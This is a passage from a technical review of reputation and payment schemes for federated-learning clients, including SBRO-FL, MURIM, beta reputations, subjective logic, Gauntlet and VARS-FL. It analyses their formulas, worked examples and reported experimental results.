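SBRO-FL pays winners what they bid, so reputation affects whether a client gets the job but not how much it earns for a given bid. This removes the cap, but also the reason to bid honestly. In the auction above, B could raise its bid from 15 to almost 25, still win, and keep the difference. Fei and colleagues explicitly assume honest bids. Clients with a strong reputation have the most room to overcharge, because the publisher gives up more by replacing them.

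The experiments used 40 clients and four datasets. In the 2026 journal version, Fei and colleagues report that final accuracy averaged 10.3% higher than with random selection, with gains above 19% on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photos of house numbers). If the average weights the four datasets equally, the other two gained less than 2% on average.

Random selection is a weak baseline for a scheme that measures each client's contribution. Fei and colleagues also didn't test SBRO-FL with individual parts removed, so the gains could come mainly from the Shapley scores, and we can't tell whether letting reputation fall faster than it rises helped.

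### MURIM, in which reputation is one part of the payment

*MURIM* has no bids. The server calculates each client's payment from its contribution C, its latency L (how long it takes to respond) and its reliability P, which serves as its reputation:

payment = a·C + b/L + c·P^ζ / (1 + exp(−(P − r₀)/s))

The constants a, b and c set the weight of each part. The last part rises steeply when reliability passes r₀, and s and ζ control the shape of that rise. Because the parts are added, a client with a reliability of zero still receives the first two unless the server removes it. In Zhang, Wu and Pan's auction, by contrast, a client with no reputation has a cap of zero, whatever it does in the current task.

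MURIM's reliability measures whether clients keep to what they have declared or agreed, not how useful they are. In one check, the server compares a client's response time with its claimed computing power. In the other, it looks for unusual contribution scores, which may mean a client added more random noise to its update than the privacy rules allow. Each check gives 1 for a pass, 0.5 for a borderline result and 0 for a failure. The server multiplies the two results, so a client that is borderline on both gets 0.25 for that round.

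The second check flags unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones, so an honest client can fail it by contributing much more than the others. Evidence accumulates over rounds, and the paper gives no rule for discounting old evidence, so a client with a long, clean record could misbehave for some time before its reliability fell much.

In MURIM's tests with skewed data, the best threshold varied a lot between datasets. On MNIST, a threshold of 0.07 removed none of the 90 honest clients and missed one of the 10 dishonest ones on average, while 0.10 caught every dishonest client but also removed 3.8 honest ones. On ADULT, an income-prediction dataset, the threshold had to be 0.20 to catch every dishonest client, and it also removed 5.1 honest ones. Accuracy is a poor guide to the best threshold. On ADULT, it fell from 56% to 47% as the threshold rose from 0.10 to 0.20, then rose to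 63% at 0.25, where the server removed 7.6 honest clients.

The paper also reports up to 85% more robustness against poisoning and noisy updates. That figure matches the comparison with DP-FedAvg, a version of federated averaging that adds noise for privacy. Poisoning lowered DP-FedAvg's accuracy by 5.92 percentage points and MURIM's by 0.87. Ordinary federated averaging lost only 1.29 points, so the attack was mild and MURIM's advantage over the usual method was less than half a point.

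*MURIM* lists truthfulness among the properties of its design but states that formal guarantees against misreporting and collusion "remain to be developed". Its checks can compare a claim about computing power with a measured response time, but the auctions depend on a client's private cost, which the server cannot observe.

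## Reputations that count good and bad rounds and forget old ones

MURIM's reliability score comes from checks that a client passes or fails. A larger group of schemes uses only such pass-or-fail results. The server accepts or rejects each update, counts both outcomes, and computes a reputation from the two counts. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this method for rating buyers and sellers in online trade.

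### The beta reputation

Suppose that a client sends a good update with some fixed probability, and that the server at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After G good rounds and B bad ones, the server's estimate of that probability follows a beta distribution. The mean of this distribution is the reputation:

reputation = (G + 1) / (G + B + 2)

The formula effectively starts every client with one good and one bad round, so a new client has a score of 0.5, and a single good round raises it to 0.67 rather than 1. A client with seven good rounds and one bad one has a score of 0.8.

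As ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out, this model assumes that behaviour never changes. To allow for change, Jøsang and Ismail multiply both counts by a forgetting factor before adding each new result:

G(t) = λ·G(t−1) + g(t)
B(t) = λ·B(t−1) + 1 − g(t)

where g(t) is 1 for a good round and 0 for a bad one. The forgetting factor does the same job as the history weight λ, with a half-life of 6.6 rounds at 0.9. The table shows a client that has 100 good rounds and then 20 bad ones.

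| Forgetting factor λ | Good count | Bad count | Share of good rounds | Reputation | Highest possible reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 100 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.83 | close to 1 |
| 0.95 | 7.1 | 12.8 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

The share of good rounds, G/(G+B), is an exponentially weighted average of ones and zeros, corrected for its starting value. The reputation differs from it because the two imaginary starting rounds never fade. With forgetting, the counts add up to at most 1/(1−λ), which is 10 at λ = 0.9, so the starting rounds always keep at least a sixth of the weight. Jøsang and Ismail observed that stronger forgetting makes a reputation settle sooner but at a less extreme value. A server therefore has to choose its threshold and λ together, because a threshold of 0.9 would exclude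 every client at λ = 0.8, even those with only good rounds.

### Telling a new client from a mediocre one

Subjective logic, a method for reasoning with incomplete evidence, replaces the single number with three that add up to 1. Jøsang and Ismail calculate them from the same counts:

belief = G / (G + B + 2)
disbelief = B / (G + B + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (G + B + 2)

Belief plus half the uncertainty equals the beta reputation.

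| Client | Good rounds | Bad rounds | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Barely tested | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mediocre | 50 | 50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

A running average that starts at 0.5 could give all three clients about the same value. The uncertainty lets the server distinguish a client worth trying out from one known to fail half the time. This only helps if the server acts on it, for example by reserving some places for uncertain clients or by giving uncertainty a weight other than one half. With a weight of 0.3, the new client's reputation is 0.30 and the mediocre client's is still 0.50.

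Uncertainty can also rise again if the counts fade in every round, including those a client misses. At λ = 0.9, a client with a perfect record has an uncertainty of 0.17 while active and 0.62 after missing 20 rounds. Its reputation falls from 0.92 to 0.69, whereas an ordinary average would not change.

### How Kang and colleagues weight the counts

*Incentive Mechanism for Reliable Federated Learning* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) used subjective logic to choose clients for training on mobile devices. A companion article, *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019), describes the selection in detail. Several task publishers recruit clients from the same pool of phones or vehicles. In each round, a publisher tests the updates for poisoning and checks whether each client's computing time fits the amount of data it was supposed to use. Updates that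 pass count as positive events, and those that fail count as negative events.

Their uncertainty u, however, is the share of data packets lost on the connection between client and publisher. Belief is (1−u)·G/(G+B), and reputation is belief plus a constant times u. At 20% packet loss, the barely tested client and the mediocre client in the table above both have belief 0.4, disbelief 0.4 and uncertainty 0.2. This version therefore doesn't distinguish little evidence from mixed evidence. G/(G+B) is undefined for a new client, and the simulations start every client at 0.5.

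The weights come from an earlier scheme for vehicle networks, *Towards Secure Blockchain-enabled Internet of Vehicles* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018). Its simulations give events from the last three days a weight of 0.6 and older ones 0.4. Negative events also get 0.6 and positive ones 0.4:

G = 0.4 · (0.6·recent good + 0.4·older good)
B = 0.6 · (0.6·recent bad + 0.4·older bad)

If the 100 good rounds in the earlier example are more than three days old and the 20 bad ones are recent, G is 16 and B is 7.2, so the share of good rounds is 0.69. That is much closer to the share with no forgetting (0.83) than to the share with a forgetting factor of 0.9 (0.12). An event loses a third of its weight after three days and keeps the rest for as long as it stays in the record, so a long good history can still hide a recent change in behavior.

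The extra weight on failures lowers the reputation of any client with a mixed record. A client with 60% good rounds ends up with a reputation of 0.5, and an honest client whose updates the detector wrongly rejects in 10% of rounds ends up with 0.86 instead of 0.90. For pass-or-fail results, this penalty is a somewhat milder version of the one in the reverse auction, where reputation fell faster than it rose.

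The companion article takes its weights from the 2018 scheme but states that positive events count for more. If the weights for positive and negative events were swapped, the client with 20 recent bad rounds would be back at 0.83, the same as with no weights.

### Merging several publishers' opinions

A publisher that has never hired a client can use the experience of others. It first averages their opinions, giving more weight to publishers that have dealt with the client often. Failures count for more in this frequency too, so a publisher that reports 50 failures has as much influence as one that reports 75 successes. The publisher then merges the average (b₂, u₂) with its own opinion (b₁, u₁):

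belief = (b₁·u₂ + b₂·u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁·u₂)

Disbelief follows the same pattern, and the merged uncertainty is u₁·u₂ divided by the same denominator. Each opinion counts in proportion to the other's uncertainty. If uncertainty measures a lack of evidence, as in Jøsang and Ismail's version, merging opinions gives the same result as adding up everyone's good and bad rounds.

When packet loss is used as the measure of uncertainty, a few rounds on a good connection can outweigh a long record on a poor one. Suppose a publisher has seen a client fail twice, with 5% packet loss, while other publishers have seen 90 good rounds and 10 bad ones, with 30% loss. If half the uncertainty counts toward reputation and the weights for recent and negative events are left out, the merged reputation is 0.12, whereas adding up the counts would give 0.88.

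Sharing opinions requires a record that no single publisher controls. Kang and colleagues keep it on a consortium blockchain, a type of shared ledger. Only pre-selected computers, here base stations and roadside units, can add blocks. This restriction makes the ledger faster than an open blockchain, and it takes fewer resources to run. Publishers sign their entries, so they can't later deny or alter them.

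The ledger protects entries after publication but can't prevent a publisher from signing a false one. The scheme relies on each publisher's own experience and on most other publishers being honest to counter false entries. A shared record also spreads honest mistakes, so if one publisher wrongly rejects a client's updates, others may stop hiring that client.

### From reputation to a contract

Only clients above a publisher's reputation threshold can take part, and contracts then determine their pay. Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019) describe these contracts in *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks*. The publisher can't see how good a client's data are, so it offers a menu of contracts, each pairing a processor speed with a payment. Clients with better data need fewer training passes, so they use less energy at the same speed.

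Suppose running at speed f costs a client with poor data f² and a client with good data half as much. The menu offers 1 for a speed of 1 and 2.6 for a speed of 2. The client with poor data breaks even on the first item and would lose 1.4 on the second. The client with good data earns 0.5 on the first item and 0.6 on the second, so each client picks the item intended for it. Each client's payment must also cover its costs, or it won't sign. A client that fails to finish or misbehaves goes on a blacklist and gets no pay.

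The contract menu can sort clients by their costs, but a saboteur may accept any contract that gives it access to the model, so the reputation check comes first. If pay depends only on the menu, a client safely above the reputation threshold gains nothing from a better reputation. The 2018 vehicle scheme avoided this by using reputation to sort participants into contract types and paying the higher types more.

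*Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, a 2021 survey, warns that clients below a selection threshold never earn rewards and tend to leave, which biases the model towards the data of those who remain. It describes one reputation scheme that holds back reputable clients with many successful transmissions so that others get a turn.

### What the simulations measured

Kang and colleagues tested their selection scheme on MNIST with ten clients. Four had images of all ten digits, four had only some of the digits, and two were attackers that had changed some of their labels. In the hardest case, the attackers had mislabelled 90% of their images, and the data of the four clients with only some digits were about as uneven as if each held just two. The shared model's accuracy was then 76.12%, 7.7% lower than with one attacker.

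In a test of how quickly reputation falls, one client behaved well for six tasks and then misbehaved 80% of the time. Its reputation at first fell faster with the weights than under ordinary subjective logic or a third method based on the difference between good and bad events. After 12 iterations, it fell faster under the third method.

The weights mattered less for the accuracy of the shared model. The third method did better at low thresholds, the weighted scheme matched it above 0.35, and all three did equally well above 0.45. A publisher with a threshold just below the starting reputation of 0.5 would have gained no accuracy from the weights. Kang and colleagues argue that the third method is unfair to good clients that make occasional mistakes, but these tests did not count wrongful exclusions.

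Higher thresholds improved accuracy, but the clients they were meant to remove included the four honest clients whose data covered only some of the digits. Losing them did little harm because four others had data for every digit.

The weights did better in the 2018 simulation, which used the recorded routes of 200 San Francisco taxis. At a threshold of 0.5, the weighted scheme detected all ten malicious roadside units. Kang and colleagues report that this detection rate was 100% higher than without the weights. Part of this advantage is automatic, because counting failures more heavily lowers the reputation of every unit with a mixed record, including honest ones.

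### The cost of a pass mark

Reducing a contribution score to pass or fail discards information. Suppose two clients have true average scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the noise in each round's score is normally distributed with σ = 0.3, and the pass mark is 0.5. The clients then pass in 63% and 37% of rounds. Telling them apart by their passes takes about one and a half times as many rounds as using the scores, so the server needs a longer memory for the same reliability.

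The loss is greater when both clients are well above the mark. With averages of 0.9 and 0.7 and σ = 0.1, the first client passes in almost every round and the second in 98% of them. The counts barely distinguish them, and neither has much reason to improve. Counting does have the advantage that a single extreme score can't affect the reputation more than any other result.

The beta reputation doesn't require a pass mark, because Jøsang and Ismail allow a result to be partly good and partly bad. A server could count a score of 0.8 as 0.8 of a good round and 0.2 of a bad one. The share of good rounds then equals the exponentially weighted average of the scores. Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving valuable transactions more weight, which would make it harder for a client to build its reputation on trivial tasks.

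### Later schemes

*Towards a Secure and Reliable Federated Learning using Blockchain* (Moudoud, Cherkaoui and Khoukhi, 2022) returns to an uncertainty that shrinks as evidence accumulates. However, its printed formula for belief includes the starting count that the uncertainty term already covers, so taken literally, it gives a new client a reputation of 1 instead of 0.5.

Half of the weight they give an opinion falls as a power of its age, and the other half depends on how certain the opinion is. If the age part is 1 divided by age and the certainty is 0.8, an opinion's weight is 0.90 after one period, 0.45 after ten and 0.41 after a hundred. As in Kang and colleagues' scheme, the weight of old evidence levels off well above zero.

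In *Trustworthy Blockchain-Assisted Federated Learning*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues also use reputation when merging updates into the shared model, so a client's reputation still matters after the client is selected.

*FREB* (An, Tang and colleagues, 2024) combines subjective logic with Shapley values to select participants for joint projects between manufacturers. Its reputation score is based on activity, contribution to the model, stability and data quality. The Shapley values show differences between useful clients that a pass mark would hide, and the stability measure can distinguish a steady client from an erratic one with the same average. An and colleagues report that, on real-world datasets, FREB reduced the effect of malicious participants while maintaining accuracy.

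FREB also adds noise to the model parameters to protect private data. If it does so before scoring, the noise affects the Shapley values too, and the server has to average over more rounds to get an equally reliable reputation.

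## Paying clients from a discounted history of contributions

Kang and colleagues use reputation to decide which clients may sign a contract, and the contract then fixes their pay. In *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow*, Wang and Zhao (2025) calculate the payment itself from the client's past contributions. They designed the system for a blockchain, where a program called a smart contract would keep each client's record and pay the client after every round.

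### From past scores to a payment

Each client gets a contribution score C in every round. The server adds up its recent scores, counting older ones less:

history = C(t) + ζ·C(t−1) + ζ²·C(t−2) + … + ζ^τ·C(t−τ)

The decay factor ζ serves the same purpose as the history weight λ. Wang and Zhao give one formula for a single client's history and another for the total over all clients, but the two number the rounds in opposite directions. Taken literally, the single-client formula gives the oldest round the most weight. The version above follows the formula for the total, which fits their explanation that recent contributions should count most.

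In the simulations, ζ is 0.9 and τ is 5, so the history covers six rounds. The newest round has 21% of the weight and the oldest has 13%. An average with λ = 0.9 and no cut-off would give 53% of its weight to rounds before these six, so the cut-off shortens the memory far more than ζ does. Clients are also paid sooner with the cut-off. If a client values a payment one round from now at 90% of a payment today, an extra unit of score keeps 81% of its value with the cut-off and 53% without it.

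The payment for a round is

payment = [α·B·(stake / total stake) + (1−α)·B·(history / total history)]·J + committee bonus

B is the pool of money for the round. The stake is a deposit of tokens that a client makes on joining and can lose for misconduct. It counts only up to three times the average stake, so a rich client can't take most of the pool. The share α is at most 0.4 and falls as a client's reputation rises, so clients with a good reputation earn mainly from their contributions. J is Jain's fairness index, which measures how equal the N clients' reputations are:

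J = (Σr)² / (N·Σr²)

J is 1 when all reputations are equal and 1/N when one of the N clients has all the reputation. (Wang and Zhao's version has an extra factor, which is practically 1 at the reputations in their simulation.) If the reputations of 15 of 100 clients fall to zero and the others are equal, J is 0.85, and every payment from the pool shrinks by 15%.

A client that scores zero in the current round gets nothing for that round, however good its history. Reputation affects pay much less than the current score does. If 100 equal clients share a pool of 1,200, each gets 12. If one client has a reputation of zero but gets a false score of 10 in every round while the others average 7, it is paid about 15. The contract describes a compliance factor that would reduce payments for violations, but the printed algorithm doesn't apply it.

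### Reputation, penalties and the committee

After a round without misconduct, a client's reputation becomes

r(t) = δ·r(t−1) + 50·q + 30·s

up to a limit of 300 in the first five rounds and 500 afterwards. Here q rises with the newest score, and s rises with the steadiness of recent scores. The history weight δ starts at 0.88 and approaches 0.95 as a client takes part in more rounds, which lengthens the half-life from 5.4 rounds to 13.5. The formula doesn't multiply the new points by 1−δ, so a higher δ also raises the level at which reputation settles. Long-serving clients therefore get a higher reputation for the same work.

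The formula barely separates useful clients from useless ones, because q is 0.5 for a score of zero and only 0.73 for the maximum score of 10. In the simulation, an honest client gains about 57 points per round, while a client that scores zero every time gains 55, partly because its scores never vary.

Only penalties can lower such a client's reputation much. The server penalizes a client whose scores are both persistently low and abnormally variable, or whose behaviour changes suddenly. Each penalty lowers the client's reputation by 30% plus a tenth of its stake, but never by more than half. A client with a reputation of 300 and a stake of 100 drops to 200 after one penalty and below 50 after four.

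A free-rider that contributes almost nothing from the start meets neither condition. If it scores 0.1 in every round and has an average reputation, its stake brings its pay to about 2.5 per round, a fifth of what an average client gets.

A committee of five clients checks and merges the updates in each round. The server ranks the clients by reputation, divides them into three layers, and draws two members from each of the top two layers and one from the lowest. Within a layer, a client's chance of being drawn is proportional to the square root of its reputation, so a client with a reputation of 400 is only twice as likely to be chosen as one with 100. Members then sit out three rounds. These rules spread the bonus of up to 40, which is more than three times an ordinary payment, but they also reserve a seat for the layer where penalized attackers end up.

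### Results from simulated scores

The simulation ran for 90 rounds with 85 honest clients and 15 attackers. It drew the honest clients' scores at random around 7 and trained no model. The attackers' scores were falsely high for the first five rounds, then zero until round 30, a mix of the two until round 60, and zero after that.

The server caught none of the attackers in the first five rounds, when they earned more than honest clients. By the eighth round it had caught 12 of the 15, probably because their scores had just fallen sharply. During the mixed phase it missed some attacks, and several attackers regained reputation.

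Over the whole run, the honest clients together earned 8.38 times as much as the attackers. But there were almost six times as many honest clients, so each earned on average about 1.5 times as much as an attacker. The final payments ranged from 4.1 to 40.5. The rule should have paid nothing to attackers that scored zero, so the simulation may not follow the printed rule exactly.

Wang and Zhao measured fairness by applying Jain's index and the Gini coefficient to the payments. Both measure equality, which is different from collaborative fairness. When the server caught more attackers, payments became less equal and Jain's index fell, which Wang and Zhao accept as desirable. Neither measure shows whether an honest client that contributes twice as much also earns more.

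They also argue that contributing the maximum is every client's best strategy. They derive an optimal contribution of C_max·ln(x−1), where C_max is the highest possible score and x depends only on fixed settings. They treat this formula as growing without limit and conclude that the optimum is the maximum, but it has a single value when the settings are fixed. The derivation also maximizes the publisher's profit, but a claim about clients' strategies has to start from what the clients gain.

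A separate experiment did train a model, using ordinary federated averaging on five cloud machines that each held part of MNIST. After 12 rounds, accuracy averaged 98.1% over ten runs. The experiment tested the workflow software that starts and connects the machines. It included no reputations or payments, so it gives no evidence about the incentives.

### The same work at different times

Suppose client A contributes 1 in each of the first five rounds and 0.1 in each of the next five, and client B does the reverse. Both contribute 5.5 in total, so a plain sum splits the reward equally. With ζ = 0.8, the last five rounds have a total weight of 3.36 and the first five 1.10. A's discounted history is then 1.10 + 0.1·3.36 = 1.44 and B's is 3.47, which gives A 29% of the reward and B 71%.

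This split applies if the server pays once, after round ten. Wang and Zhao's system pays after every round, and that reverses the result:

| How past rounds count | A's share, one payment after round ten | A's share, equal pool paid every round |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 9% | 50% |
| Last six rounds, ζ = 0.9 | 19% | 68% |
| All rounds, ζ = 0.8 | 29% | 68% |
| All rounds, plain sum | 50% | 76% |

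When the server pays every round, A gets 91% of the pool during its five good rounds, then keeps earning from those rounds while B does most of the work. B's good rounds would earn it similar income later, but training ends first, which is the end-of-training effect again. With payments every round, any memory favours the client that worked first, and the only rule in the table that pays equally for equal work is the one with no memory.

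Whether the 29% is fair depends on what the reward is for. A server that pays at the end might favour clients that are still working, because A's early effort is of little use if A has stopped and the model still needs updates. But A's work was arguably no less valuable for coming first, and B's updates improved a model that A had helped to build.

### Do early rounds deserve more?

Some evidence supports A. *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (2021) proposes that the first phase of training has a lasting effect on the final model. If clients train on only part of the data in this phase, no amount of later training on all of it can fully make up for this. The paper reports this pattern across several popular models and datasets.

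*Carpe Diem* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) builds a payment scheme on this finding. The server offers clients a menu of contracts that pays more for joining early and working hard in the critical period. In tests on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the scheme needed up to 47.6% fewer clients than other incentive schemes and converged up to 300% faster, with competitive accuracy.

These findings justify attracting enough good data early, but they don't establish what each early contributor deserves. If ten clients hold similar data, losing one in the first rounds may do no lasting harm. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the cause of critical periods is still unclear, so a server's operator can't assume that these periods will be equally long or equally important in every project.

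If scores shrink as training converges, a plain sum favours early rounds. Suppose the same work earns a score 20% lower in each successive round. A plain sum then gives A 71% and B 29%. Discounting with ζ = 0.8 cancels the decline exactly, and the two get equal shares. Weighting recent rounds more heavily can therefore correct this bias without favouring late work, but only if ζ matches the rate at which scores shrink, and that rate changes during training.

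Dividing each score by the round's total removes the need to estimate the rate. A then gets 0.91 in each of its good rounds and 0.09 in each of the others, B gets the reverse, and their undiscounted sums are equal. But late in training, the real gains may be smaller than the measurement noise, and dividing by a tiny total magnifies that noise while still giving the round full weight.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, found that a client's loss-based score could vary widely even between neighbouring rounds when its strategy stayed the same. Rankings within a round were more informative, because clients that had processed more data tended to rank higher. The paper's method therefore ranks a few clients in each round and uses the ranks to update a running rating.

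In a simulation with three clients, the loss scores fluctuated, but the rating quickly separated a client training on twice the usual data from a normal client and from one that had fallen three rounds behind. Lidin and colleagues didn't test whether paying by rank produces a better model than paying by raw score. Ranking also counts a narrow win as much as a wide one.

### Running totals and participation bonuses

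Ji, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Core-selecting Incentive Mechanism for Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, give every round full weight. Their mechanism divides the benefit of each round so that no group of clients would gain much by leaving with the server to train separately. Among the divisions that meet this condition, it looks for one that gives each client close to what that client adds to the whole group. A client's surplus is the benefit it gets from the model plus its payment, and its reputation is the sum of its surpluses so far.

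The server calculates each payment from the current round and uses the running total only to weight updates in the shared model. Clients are therefore not paid directly for old work again, but the running total slows the model's response to change. If surpluses match the contributions in the earlier example, B's updates have only 9% of the two clients' combined weight in round 6, when B starts to contribute the most, and still only 45% in round 10. As in RFFL, reputation also affects the scores, which could reinforce an early lead.

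Ji and colleagues tested the mechanism on MNIST with five clients and ten rounds. One client added noise to its data, withheld some of it or used wrong labels, and it generally earned less the more it did so. Wrong labels reduced its earnings most, while 10% noise slightly raised them by reducing overfitting. Ten rounds are too few to show how a total changes over hundreds of rounds.

A participation bonus rewards presence directly. In Wu and Seneviratne (2025), in *Blockchain-based Framework for Scalable and Incentivized Federated Learning*, the formula is

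reward = S·(1 + α·share of rounds joined)

where S measures how well the client's update agrees with the combined update, scaled by the client's share of the data. A and B both took part in all ten rounds, so they get the same bonus rate and the same total. The timing of their work makes no difference, provided that the server applies the final rate to every round.

The bonus can also reward clients for sending almost worthless updates. Suppose α is 0.5 and a client scores 1 in five of ten rounds. If it skips the other five, it earns 5·1.25 = 6.25. If it sends almost worthless updates in them, it earns at least 5·1.5 = 7.5, or 20% more. A server could prevent this by counting only rounds in which a client reaches a minimum score.

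The framework also keeps an undiscounted total of each client's scores to check long-term fairness, but the reward formula doesn't use it. Wu and Seneviratne measured only the computation needed to run the system on a blockchain and state that the incentives have not been evaluated.

A third option is to reduce a client's reputation only while it is absent. *Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems* (Shrestha, 2026) proposes a trust score that decays exponentially while a client is inactive and recovers when its work improves. The server divides each round's budget among accepted updates according to their accuracy gain and the client's trust. Unlike a participation bonus, this decay makes a recent absence matter more than an old one. Shrestha presents it as a theoretical framework, so its effect on clients' behaviour is unknown.

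### A live system with running scores

The ranking method of Lidin and colleagues is part of Gauntlet, which has paid real tokens for training work on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for AI-related tasks. In Gauntlet's first run, anyone could join without approval, and the participants trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds.

Gauntlet multiplies the client's rating by a second running number, μ, which indicates whether the client has done its own work. The server assigns each client different data. If the client's update lowers the loss more on those data than on random data, the result for that round is +1, and otherwise it is usually −1. μ is the exponential moving average of these results. A client that copies someone else's update should get about as many +1s as −1s, so its μ and its pay drift towards zero.

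Faster checks catch late updates, wrong formats and outdated models. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so three failures in a row reduce it to about 42% of its earlier value. Only five clients get the full evaluation in each round, so μ covers more rounds of training than its history weight alone would suggest.

The server subtracts the lowest score from every client's score, squares the results and pays in proportion. Squaring discourages users from splitting their computers between several accounts. If the lowest score is zero, one client with a score of 10 gets twice as much as two clients with 5 each combined. Squaring also makes mistakes more expensive, since a failed check that lowers a score by 25% lowers its square by 44%.

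The model did about as well on three standard tests as one trained conventionally for the same number of rounds. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) then used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 were active in each round, and the server used updates from 16.9 of them. Each participant was expected to have at least eight high-end graphics processors, which is far more computing power than a phone has.

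Both runs show that paying participants by running scores can keep a long project supplied with useful work from strangers. Neither compared different history weights or payment rules, so it is unclear how much the scoring contributed. The value of the tokens and the network's rules also affect what participants earn. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) treats the network's existing rewards as based on stake and simulates a rule that ties them more closely to performance. At one setting, the correlation between performance and reward rose by only about 0.03 for the participants who do the work.

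Gauntlet's participants train on public web text, so the server can assign the data and check whether a client used them. Most federations can't run this check because their clients' data are private.

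## VARS-FL, which selects clients by their last five scores

VARS-FL needs no access to its clients' data, only a validation set that the server holds. The scheme dates from May 2026 and uses reputation only to decide which clients train in the next round. A client that the server doesn't pick produces no new score, so a mistaken reputation can last for a long time. This problem matters less when reputation only sets clients' pay.

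### How the server fills the places

The experiments in *VARS-FL* have 100 clients and ten places per round. The server compares the validation loss of the shared model at the start of the round with the loss of each client's own trained model. The fall in loss is the client's improvement, and a rise counts as zero. The server then computes

score = max(ε, improvement / largest improvement in the round)

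where ε is a small positive floor. The best client in a round scores about 1 even late in training, when all improvements are small. But the score also depends on who else took part. A client that lowers the loss by 0.02 scores 1 if nobody does better, and 0.2 if another client lowers it by 0.10.

The reputation combines recent scores with experience:

reputation = (mean of the last five scores) · ln(1 + rounds joined)

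For roughly the first 15 rounds, the server picks clients uniformly at random. After that, it gives seven of the ten places to the clients with the highest reputations and draws the other three at random from the rest. It merges all ten updates with ordinary federated averaging, so reputation doesn't affect a client's weight in the model.

### A bonus that grows with experience

The average of five scores forgets quickly, about as fast as an exponentially weighted average with λ = 0.67. The participation term never forgets.

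| Client | Mean of last five scores | Rounds joined | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.5 | 50 | 1.97 |
| Challenger | 0.9 | 5 | 1.61 |
| Challenger, three rounds later | 0.9 | 8 | 1.98 |
| Newcomer with a perfect first score | 1.0 | 1 | 0.69 |

The server ranks the incumbent above the challenger, although the challenger's updates are much better. The challenger would overtake the incumbent after three more rounds if the incumbent's record did not change. But if clients like the incumbent fill the seven reputation places, the challenger can get only one of the three random places. Its chance of selection is then 3 in 93 per round, so it joins once every 31 rounds on average, while the incumbent joins every round and its bonus keeps growing.

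The term also weakens the incentive to keep working, because the incumbent could let its average drop to 0.41 before this challenger overtook it. Luck in the opening rounds affects reputation too. A client that happens to train four times and averages 0.5 has a reputation of 0.80, which is higher than any client that trained once can have.

### Results on network attacks

*VARS-FL* tests the scheme on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of network traffic from connected devices with 14 kinds of attack and one class of normal traffic. Some clients held a single class and others held all 15. The comparison includes random selection and two schemes that favour clients on whose data the shared model has a high loss. Power-of-Choice uses only the loss, while Oort also uses the client's speed. The table gives averages over three runs of 100 rounds, with standard deviations for accuracy. Macro F1 weights every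 class equally, however rare.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Rounds to reach 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.7% ± 4.2 | 0.56 | 99, never, never |
| Oort | 68.7% ± 10.4 | 0.52 | never in any run |
| Power-of-Choice | 79.3% ± 2.0 | 0.59 | 99, 93, 67 |
| VARS-FL | 81.9% ± 0.4 | 0.64 | 63, 60, 58 |

VARS-FL also reached 75% accuracy in 16 to 20 rounds, compared with 27 to 32 for random selection. That lead is hard to attribute to reputation, because VARS-FL had selected clients at random for most of those rounds. Accuracy also fluctuates during training, so one good round is enough to cross a threshold. The number of rounds taken to reach 80% is better evidence, because VARS-FL had been using reputation for over 40 rounds by then.

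The paper gives no results for other window lengths, other random shares or a version without the participation term, so the contribution of each is unknown. Its only test of the design replaces the validation set of 110,407 samples with a class-balanced set of 2,250. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points and macro F1 by 0.005. *VARS-FL* describes every change as smaller than one percentage point, but precision fell from 80.3% to 73.9%.

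### When recent scores are old

The window holds a client's last five scores, however old they are. For a client that trains every round, they cover five rounds. A client selected only at random needs about 155 rounds to collect five new scores, which is longer than the whole experiment, so a bad score from round 3 would probably still be in its window at the end.

About a fifth of clients miss all of the first 15 rounds and so have no scores by then. On average, about one client in 100 never trains. If ten places in every round were filled at random, a given client's chance of missing all 100 rounds would be about 1 in 40,000.

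Cho, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit-based Communication-Efficient Client Selection Strategies for Federated Learning*, showed that giving priority to clients with a high loss can work worse than random selection if the losses are out of date. This happened when they trained a simple model on synthetic data with 30 clients, and the server used the loss from each client's last participation instead of asking for the current one. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), old losses still helped when clients' data were fairly similar, but did worse than the researchers' own method when the data were more skewed.

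### Random places and bonuses for absence

The simplest remedy, which VARS-FL uses, is to select some clients at random. It fills three places in ten this way, which guarantees every client a chance but favors good clients no more than bad ones. *FLASH-RL* (Bouaziz, Benmeziane and colleagues, 2023) starts with 90% random choices and lowers the share to 20%, or 35% on MNIST. This suits a fixed group of clients, but a client that joins late is less likely to be chosen at random. FLASH-RL's reputation formula gives history a weight of only 0.4, so a score loses more than half its influence as soon as the client gets another. But a low weight on history can't correct a score if the client never trains again.

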